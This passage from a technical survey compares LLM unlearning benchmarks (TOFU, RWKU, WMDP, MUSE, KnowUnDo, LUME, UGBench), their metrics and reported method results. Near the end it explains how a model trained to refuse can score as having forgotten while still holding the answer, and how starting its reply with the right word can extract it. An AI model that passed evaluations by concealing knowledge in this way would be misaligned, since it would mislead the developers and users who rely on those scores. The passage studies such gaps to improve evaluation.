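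The methods overlap more than their names suggest. NPO is DPO without the preferred answer, and Zhang and colleagues count DPO as an unlearning method when its settings make harmful answers sufficiently unlikely. Safe Unlearning also includes training on refusals. In their experiments, the important difference was whether training acted on the harmful answer as well as on the request.

Unlearning would still have an advantage if its effects lasted longer. Atil and colleagues suggest that it can weaken the toxic directions that preference training leaves in place, but they don't report whether toxicity returns after further training. The effects of Exclusive Unlearning did not survive further training on 400 examples. Until a method's effects do survive, a developer has little reason to prefer unlearning for stopping a chatbot from insulting people.

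Filtering has the best evidence of durability, but O'Brien and colleagues showed this only for knowledge. Filtering is harder to apply to behaviour because, like a forget set, it depends on selecting individual documents. A filter could remove openly abusive text, but it could do little about the stories in which nearly every nurse is a woman, because it would have no reason to reject any single story.

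## How benchmarks keep the categories apart

Researchers usually test an unlearning method on a benchmark, a shared set of texts and questions with fixed scoring rules. The reason its designers give for removing information can differ from what their questions measure. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by privacy, but its questions cover the careers of invented authors. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses facts about famous people, and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses news articles and the Harry Potter novels. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents KnowUnDo, which sorts material by what the law lets a model keep. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues), made for an unlearning competition at the SemEval 2025 workshop, combines stories with biographies. The table also includes WMDP, by Li and colleagues, and UGBench, by Wang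 and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Stated reason | What the model should lose | Where it learned this | Retrained reference | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Privacy | Facts about invented authors | Extra training | Yes | Truth ratio, usefulness on other questions |
| RWKU | Privacy, copyright, safety | Facts about 200 famous people | Main training | No | Blanks, questions, attacks, neighbouring facts |
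| WMDP | Safety | Hazardous knowledge | Main training | No | Four-choice accuracy |
| MUSE | Privacy, copyright | Wording, facts and traces of training | Extra training | Yes | Recitation, answers, membership inference |
| KnowUnDo | Privacy, copyright | Private details, rewritten or extended books | Extra training | No | Share of answers lost and kept |
| LUME | Privacy, copyright | Stories, invented biographies, real biographies | Extra training, plus main training for the real ones | No | Recitation, exact answers, membership inference |
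| UGBench | Privacy, harm | Facts, including reworded and connected ones | Mostly extra training | Yes | Word overlap, probability of the answer |

Some benchmarks give a model extra training on the material it will later be made to forget. Researchers can then build a reference model for comparison by repeating only the extra training without that material, instead of retraining from scratch. If the material is invented, they also know every text the model learned it from. But methods that succeed on these benchmarks may not work as well on facts the model learned during its main training.

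### TOFU and its invented authors

Maini and colleagues designed their test around a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget that article. They had GPT-4 invent the 200 authors later used to test NPO, and write 20 questions and answers about each. In an early trial, most of the invented authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with words like "shadows" and "whispers" in the title. The researchers therefore chose details such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took title words from real books. The model first learns all 4,000 answers and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

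One of their measures is word overlap (ROUGE-L recall), the share of words in the original answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. It measures factual knowledge only roughly. For the ten-word answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", a model that repeated the sentence but ended it with "Romance" would score 80% despite getting the fact wrong, while one that correctly answered just "Historical Fiction" would score 20%. Llama-2-7B scored 36% even before any training on the authors.

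The truth ratio compares right and wrong answers directly:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a reworded version of the correct answer to question $q$, and $\mathcal{A}$ contains five wrong answers in the same form. $|\tilde a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. For instance, a ten-token answer with a total probability of 0.6% averages 60% per token.

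Suppose the original model assigns a per-token probability of 60% to the correct genre and 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15% to five wrong ones. The wrong answers average 20%, so the truth ratio, which rises as the model forgets, is 20/60, or 0.33. After unlearning, the correct answer drops to 30% and the wrong ones average 24%, so the ratio rises to 24/30, or 0.8.

The aim is to match the retrained reference's ratio, not to reach the highest ratio or a ratio of 1. If unlearning pushed the correct answer down to 5% and left the wrong ones at 24%, the ratio would be 4.8, but a model never trained on text about Montenegro would have no basis for giving her real genre such a low probability. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) compares two versions of a method. The version with ratios closer to 1 matched the retrained reference less well, because the reference's own ratios are further from 1.

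Maini and colleagues therefore compute the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained reference, and compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

$$D=\sup_x\left|F_{\text{unlearned}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

$F(x)$ is the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most $x$, so $D$ is the largest gap between the two distributions. The test converts $D$ into a p-value, which Maini and colleagues call forget quality. A value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the models. For a model trained on all 200 authors and a reference model trained without 20 of them, the p-value was about $2\times10^{-19}$.

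The p-value also depends on the number of questions. By the standard approximation, a largest gap of 10 percentage points gives a p-value of about 0.99 with the 40 questions on two authors, but about 0.04 with the 400 questions on 20 authors. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on the two-author version with a gap that would make it fail the 20-author version.

None of the four methods in the original study reached 0.05 when removing two authors, even after ten passes through the forget set. Some passed the test when removing more authors, but the models became unusable, and one answer about an author's plans ended in "running running running". The damage was greatest on related material. When ten authors were removed by combining gradient ascent with training on the retain set, Llama-2-7B lost a good deal of what it knew about the other invented authors, less about real ones and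 very little about the world in general.

Later methods score much higher. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for forgetting two authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) applies it to a series of removal requests, then tests the model once at the end on everything it should have forgotten. A method therefore scores lower if the model recovers information removed earlier in the series.

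Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that forget quality depends significantly on whether the tester uses the original answers or paraphrases. *GUARD* (2025) averages the probabilities of the wrong answers with a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one. This changes little when the probabilities are similar, but lowers the ratio considerably when one of them is very low.

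The stated reason for TOFU is privacy, but its questions test facts. Most are about things a real author would want people to know, such as their genre, awards and books. Tian and colleagues also invented authors for KnowUnDo, but they expect the model to keep an author's genre, birth and awards. A model that succeeded completely on TOFU would therefore have forgotten too much by KnowUnDo's standard. Maini and colleagues say TOFU aims to remove everything about a person. They leave it to later work to remove a single answer about someone, which is what many privacy requests would involve.

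### Famous people in RWKU

RWKU comes closest to a pure test of factual unlearning. Jin and colleagues wanted facts that models had already learned in their main training, so they chose the 200 people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages from a list of famous people. Maini and colleagues had argued that forgetting such people makes little sense and matters less for privacy. That objection is fair if the benchmark is meant to represent privacy requests, but famous people are better suited to testing whether a method can remove a well-established fact.

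The developer receives only the model and an instruction such as "forget Stephen King". Jin and colleagues provide no forget set or retain set because handling sensitive texts again could leak them, and because it would be very hard to find every text from which the model learned about King. They suggest having the model write passages about him to use as a forget set.

The benchmark tests forgetting with 13,131 prompts. Of these, 3,268 are Wikipedia sentences with a blank to fill in, 2,879 are ordinary questions, and 6,984 are attacks of nine types, such as role play, reversed questions and instructions to start the answer in a certain way. GPT-4 wrote the prompts. The researchers kept only those that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, then checked them by hand. Another 11,379 prompts cover people and things linked from each person's Wikipedia page, which the model should still know about.

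On RWKU, unlearned models revealed more in response to adversarial attacks and fill-in-the-blank prompts than to ordinary questions, so a test with ordinary questions alone would have overstated the forgetting. All the methods traded off removing facts about the target against keeping neighbouring ones, and removing facts about several people at once was much harder than removing facts about one. Gradient ascent, NPO and a simple instruction in the prompt did relatively well. The instruction leaves the weights unchanged, so a method can do well on RWKU without removing anything from the model.

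RWKU has no retrained reference, which makes a low score hard to interpret. If an unlearned model still produces 11% of the words in the correct answers about King, that could be leftover knowledge or ordinary guessing. To confirm that models knew the 200 people, Jin and colleagues compared text about those people with Wikipedia pages too recent for the models to have trained on. Questions drawn from such pages could help by measuring how well a model does on people it has never encountered. An unlearned model should do about as badly on King.

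### Multiple choice in WMDP

Li and colleagues built WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to measure hazardous knowledge. *TULIP* (2026) counts 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Jin and colleagues give a total of 4,157, perhaps for an earlier version. An unlearning method does well if the model's accuracy on these questions falls to 25%, the level expected from guessing, while the model keeps its general knowledge.

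With 1,273 questions, guessing would nearly always give a score between 22% and 28%, so RMU's biosecurity score of 31.2% was close to chance but probably above it. The right target may also be higher than 25%, because a model that had never trained on the dangerous papers might use general biology to rule out a few implausible answers. Unlearning until the score falls to 25% could then remove some of that general biology too.

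WMDP's four-choice questions test whether a model can recognise a fact, but not whether it can guide someone through a procedure, which is help that may matter more to a person planning harm. They also don't measure willingness to help, because a model can answer neutral questions without assisting anyone.

### Wording, facts and membership in MUSE

Lee and colleagues designed MUSE around the different things a data owner might object to. Their model trains on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and must then forget some of the articles or all of the novels. Two of the scores are

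$$\text{VerbMem}=\frac{1}{|D_F|}\sum_{x\in D_F}\text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{[:l]}),\,x_{[l+1:]}\big)\qquad\text{KnowMem}=\frac{1}{|Q_F|}\sum_{(q,a)\in Q_F}\text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\,a\big)$$

For VerbMem, the model $f$ receives the first $l$ tokens of a text $x$ from the forget set $D_F$, and the score measures how closely its continuation matches the original. For KnowMem, the model answers questions $q$ about the texts from a set $Q_F$, and the score compares its answers with the correct answers $a$. The ROUGE score used here also reflects how much the model adds that isn't in the original.

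The separation between wording and facts is useful but imperfect. One knowledge question about the novels is what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the answer is a line of dialogue, "There's more in the frying pan". A model that had lost the wording could fail that question even if it still knew the plot. The novels also share many facts with the retain set, which is made up of pages from a fan website about the same books. The model is supposed to forget what happens in the novels but still answer questions about the spells in them.

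One of the news questions is about the position that the MP Stuart McDonald has taken up. Copyright doesn't protect that fact, so a publisher's copyright request would justify a low VerbMem score but not a low KnowMem score.

The third score, PrivLeak, uses membership inference. Min-K% Prob, the test behind it, looks at the tokens a model found least likely in a text, because a text from the training data tends to contain fewer surprises. Lee and colleagues compare texts from the forget set with similar texts the model never saw:

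$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearned}})-\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrained}})}{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrained}})}$$

The AUC matches the signs that Lee and colleagues describe if it is read as the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set text is less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. For the retrained reference, this should be about 0.5. If the forget-set texts are still familiar to the unlearned model, its AUC might be 0.1 and PrivLeak −80%. If unlearning has made them less familiar than unseen texts, the AUC might be 0.9 and PrivLeak +80%. Both results reveal which texts were in the forget set, so the best score is zero.

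In the tests by Lee and colleagues, NPO and task arithmetic were especially effective at removing both wording and knowledge, but both made the models much less useful, and NPO often left signs that a text had been in the training data. Only one of the eight methods avoided severe leakage. *GROM* (2026) reports a PrivLeak above 100 for NPO on the news articles and −3.8 for its own method. NPO's large positive score means that it suppressed the articles too strongly. The model no longer recites them, but anyone who measures its predictions can tell which articles it was trained to forget.

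A difference of a few points in PrivLeak may mean little. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary a lot between random samples of texts. The gap between −3.8 and more than 100 is probably too large for this variation to explain.

The opposite signs also show a conflict between MUSE and RWKU, which includes membership tests too. Jin and colleagues count a higher loss on text about the forgotten person as better, with no upper limit. A model that assigned very low probability to every sentence about Stephen King would therefore do very well on their test and badly on MUSE. "Resists membership inference" means different things in the two papers, which makes sense if RWKU is about losing a fact and MUSE is about hiding the training data.

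### What KnowUnDo lets a model keep

Tian and colleagues give the example of a model that should forget where J. K. Rowling lives but still be able to name her best-known work. They found that existing unlearning methods tend to remove both facts, so their benchmark, KnowUnDo, divides questions about the same person or book into an Unlearn Scope and a Retention Scope.

The benchmark's privacy part uses fictional authors and puts their parents, email and home addresses in the Unlearn Scope. The copyright part uses 30 books. Requests to revise or extend a book belong to the Unlearn Scope, because US law gives the copyright owner control over derivative works. Reviews, recommendations and basic information belong to the Retention Scope, along with books whose copyright has expired. The privacy part has 510 questions to forget and 549 to keep, and the copyright part has 477 to forget and 1,113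 to keep.

The two main scores are simple shares. Unlearn Success is the share of forget questions for which the model's most likely answer $y$ is no longer the stored answer $y_u$, and Retention Success is the share of other questions for which it still is:

$$\text{Unlearn Success}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y P_{\theta'}(y\mid x_u)\ne y_u\}\right]$$

where $x_u$ is the question and $\theta'$ stands for the weights after unlearning. Taken literally, the formula counts any change as success, so a model that gave the same home address in a different sentence would pass. For an email address this matters less, because an answer that contains the right string is easy to check by other means.

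The copyright half of the benchmark tests something closer to a tendency, the model's willingness to produce derivative works, than to factual knowledge in the usual sense. Extending a novel means writing something new, and a model could decline to do it without forgetting any of the plot. The benchmark applies the same pair of scores to this behaviour and to private facts, so an average over both halves would be hard to interpret.

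Gradient ascent removed the private details but also much of what the model should have kept. Combining it with training on the Retention Scope helped. Tian and colleagues' method, MemFlex, changes only the parts of the model where the updates for forgetting are large and point in a different direction from the updates for keeping. It gave the best balance between forgetting and keeping on the private data, but its Unlearn Success was only modest, and lower than that of gradient ascent.

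### Stories and two kinds of biography in LUME

Ramakrishna and colleagues object to testing unlearning on real novels, because Wikipedia and social media discuss the same plots and researchers can't control those sources. Their benchmark, LUME, instead uses 393 short stories that a language model wrote for it. It also has 405 invented biographies with contact details and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. About half of each group belongs to the forget set. The model has to complete a passage from every document and answer questions about it, so researchers can distinguish differences between kinds of material from differences between the ways a model reveals it.

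Each invented biography contains a date of birth, a social security number, a phone number, an email address and a home address, with one question about each. An answer is correct only if it matches the stored answer exactly, ignoring capitalization. Exact matching suits phone numbers much better than word overlap does, but it is strict for facts in the stories, where "in Ottawa" might be marked wrong if the stored answer is "Ottawa".

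The email question shows why a benchmark needs a reference. Every invented address is the person's first and last names followed by the same domain. A model that had never trained on the forgotten biographies could learn this pattern from the other 202 and give the right address for anyone. A retrained reference might therefore get one question in five right, and a method that lowered the score to zero would have gone further than retraining.

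None of the four methods Ramakrishna and colleagues tried could make a model forget one half of the documents and retain the other. Gradient ascent and two variants with retain losses reduced recitation and question-answering scores to zero on both the forget and retain sets, although with one variant the model later recovered some of the retained material. NPO was less destructive and preserved more general knowledge than the other three.

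The methods rank differently on the membership test. The attacker's success rate was 100% before unlearning. It fell to 50%, the level of chance, after gradient ascent, but stayed high after NPO. Gradient ascent would be the better method by this test alone, even though it wrecked the model.

NPO therefore failed the membership tests in both MUSE and LUME, but apparently in opposite ways. The model assigned too low a probability to the forgotten news articles in MUSE, and still assigned too high a probability to the forgotten texts in LUME. The experiments differ in the strength of unlearning, which may fully explain the results. A developer would still learn very little from the claim that NPO "leaks private data" without knowing the direction of the failure.

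### Reworded, reversed and connected questions

Wang and colleagues built UGBench to test whether a model that has unlearned an answer also fails neighbouring questions. They adjusted the methods to leave the models about equally useful, which makes the comparison fairer but means some methods were applied less strongly than they could have been. The table gives results for Llama2-7B after forgetting ten of TOFU's authors. Probability is the average probability per token that the model gives the original answer. PERMU, Wang and colleagues' own method, disturbs the sensitive words of a question, such as the subject's name, so that the model fails to recall the fact, and uses the resulting predictions to guide training.

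| Method | Original questions: word overlap | Original questions: probability | Reworded questions: word overlap | Reworded questions: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 39.6% | 14.6% | 35.8% | 12.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 73.2% | 83.4% | 46.0% | 60.2% |
| NPO | 71.0% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 61.5% |
| Training on "I don't know", with a retain loss | 36.6% | 87.1% | 27.8% | 65.4% |
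| PERMU | 34.9% | 39.0% | 29.6% | 31.6% |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO revealed less when answering reworded questions than when answering the original ones, though they were far from the retrained reference on both. This differs slightly from the paper's conclusion that existing methods don't generalise to reworded questions. The model had learned the facts from one wording per question and may never have been as good at answering others.

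Rewording made less difference on a set of questions about the Harry Potter books, where the models had forgotten very little in either wording. Thirteen existing methods left word overlap at 87–100% on the original questions and 84–98% on the reworded ones, for which the reference scored 41%.

Wang and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and ZsRE, a collection of simple facts from model-editing research, for the harder neighbouring questions. The next table shows word overlap with the correct answer.

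| Method | Reversed question | Subject under another name | Question that needs the fact as a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 50.4% | 50.4% | 49.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 84.5% | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| NPO | 85.3% | 92.1% | 99.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 87.2% | 64.8% | 81.7% |
| PERMU | 74.0% | 86.5% | 85.6% |

Unlearning had the least effect on questions that need the forgotten fact as a step, and after NPO the model still answered them almost perfectly. It may still have held the fact and used it. But Wang and colleagues first trained the model on the dataset, and if that training included these questions, the model could have memorised their answers separately.

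One set of reference figures may be a copying error, because the published results for reversed questions and for renamed subjects are identical to the last digit on every measure, even though the two sets contain different numbers of questions. The figures still show that a score of zero would be the wrong target, since a model trained without the forget set gets about half the words right.

A model with more training in reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, did somewhat better. After NPO, its word overlap was 57.5% on the forget questions, 58.9% on reworded ones and 74.2% on connected ones. Wang and colleagues also looked inside models after gradient ascent, though only on a few examples, and found that the first word of the correct answer rose rapidly in the rankings in the middle layers. This fits the view that gradient ascent leaves much of the recall process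 in place.

### Whether a refusal should count as forgetting

Word overlap and probability give very different results for the model that learned to reply "I don't know". Its word overlap is 36.6%, lower than the reference's 39.6%, so by that measure it has forgotten the authors completely. But its probability is still 87.1%, which indicates that it has forgotten almost nothing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct answer has 20 tokens. The model gives the first token a probability of only 10%, because it usually starts a refusal instead, but once that token is there it gives each of the other 19 a probability of 99%. The average per token is then

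$$\left(0.1\times0.99^{19}\right)^{1/20}\approx0.88$$

Most users would see a refusal, but someone who could make the model begin its reply with the right word would get nearly the whole answer. One of the attack types in RWKU works this way.

Yoon and colleagues object to scoring unlearning only by whether the model fails to give an answer. This favours methods designed to block answers, because they optimise the score directly, and researchers come to regard more reliable blocking as better unlearning. They note that several later papers use TOFU's questions but leave out its retrained reference, so those papers test whether the model withholds answers rather than whether it resembles a model that never saw the data. In their view, RWKU measures how robustly a model suppresses knowledge, and WMDP measures how far it loses a capability. MUSE compares the results of membership tests with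 those of a retrained model, but for wording and knowledge it simply treats lower scores as better.

The results from TOFU support this. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* found that several methods had much lower word overlap than the retrained model because their answers were mostly nonsense. Those methods would have ranked best if lower overlap counted as better.

Output tests are reasonable when the only aim is to control what users see, as Yoon and colleagues accept. Neighbouring questions also guard against the simplest form of cheating, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on RWKU's 13,131 prompts about the targets but fail the 11,379 about their neighbours.

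Testing a model with questions, rather than comparing it with a retrained model, is easier to defend for facts than for documents. A model retrained without a few chosen documents about Stephen King would still know who he is, so it is the wrong reference when the request is to remove that fact. A demanding set of questions comes closer to measuring whether the fact has been removed. Qiu and colleagues don't think a retrained model can serve as a direct reference for large models, and they restate the goal as no longer memorising the forget set while preserving everything else.

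But neighbouring questions can't distinguish a model that has lost the facts about King from one that recognises his name and refuses to answer, because both would still know about other authors. The attacks in RWKU make this less of a problem, since a refusal that survived all of them would be useful in practice, but someone with access to the weights isn't limited to prompts. Output tests are therefore adequate for claims about what users of a hosted chatbot will see, but they are weak evidence that the model no longer holds the fact. Yoon and colleagues are right to want these two claims kept separate.

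### Which measure fits which claim

A benchmark score supports an unlearning claim only if the test suits the type of information or behaviour the model is supposed to have lost. The table lists common claims and the tests relevant to each.

| Claim about the model | Suitable test | What a good result looks like | Benchmarks that include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't recite a passage | Continue the passage from its opening | No closer to the original than the retrained reference gets | MUSE, LUME |
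| It won't give a fact to users | Direct, reworded and adversarial questions | No better than on people it has never encountered | RWKU, and UGBench for rewording |
| It doesn't help users to deduce a fact | Reversed and connected questions | No better than a model without the fact | UGBench, and RWKU for reversal |
| It won't give a phone number | Exact match on the string | Almost never correct | LUME |
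| It shows no effect of certain training texts | Truth ratios or membership inference | Indistinguishable from the retrained reference | TOFU, MUSE |
| It lacks hazardous knowledge | Four-choice questions, plus tasks that require a procedure | As poor as a model trained without the material | WMDP, for the questions only |
| It kept what it should | Questions about the same or related subjects | Unchanged from the original model, or from the reference if there is one | KnowUnDo, RWKU, TOFU |

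If a model's answers still include the name of a company's former chief executive, RWKU results are more useful to the company than TOFU results, because the model learned her name from many sources during its main training. LUME results are more useful to a person whose phone number appeared on one web page, provided that the developer also checks for exact strings in longer answers.

None of the seven benchmarks can show whether a chatbot has stopped insulting customers, because a lower score on factual questions is not evidence either way. Maini and colleagues deliberately leave out harmful behaviour because they consider aligning models with human values a separate field.
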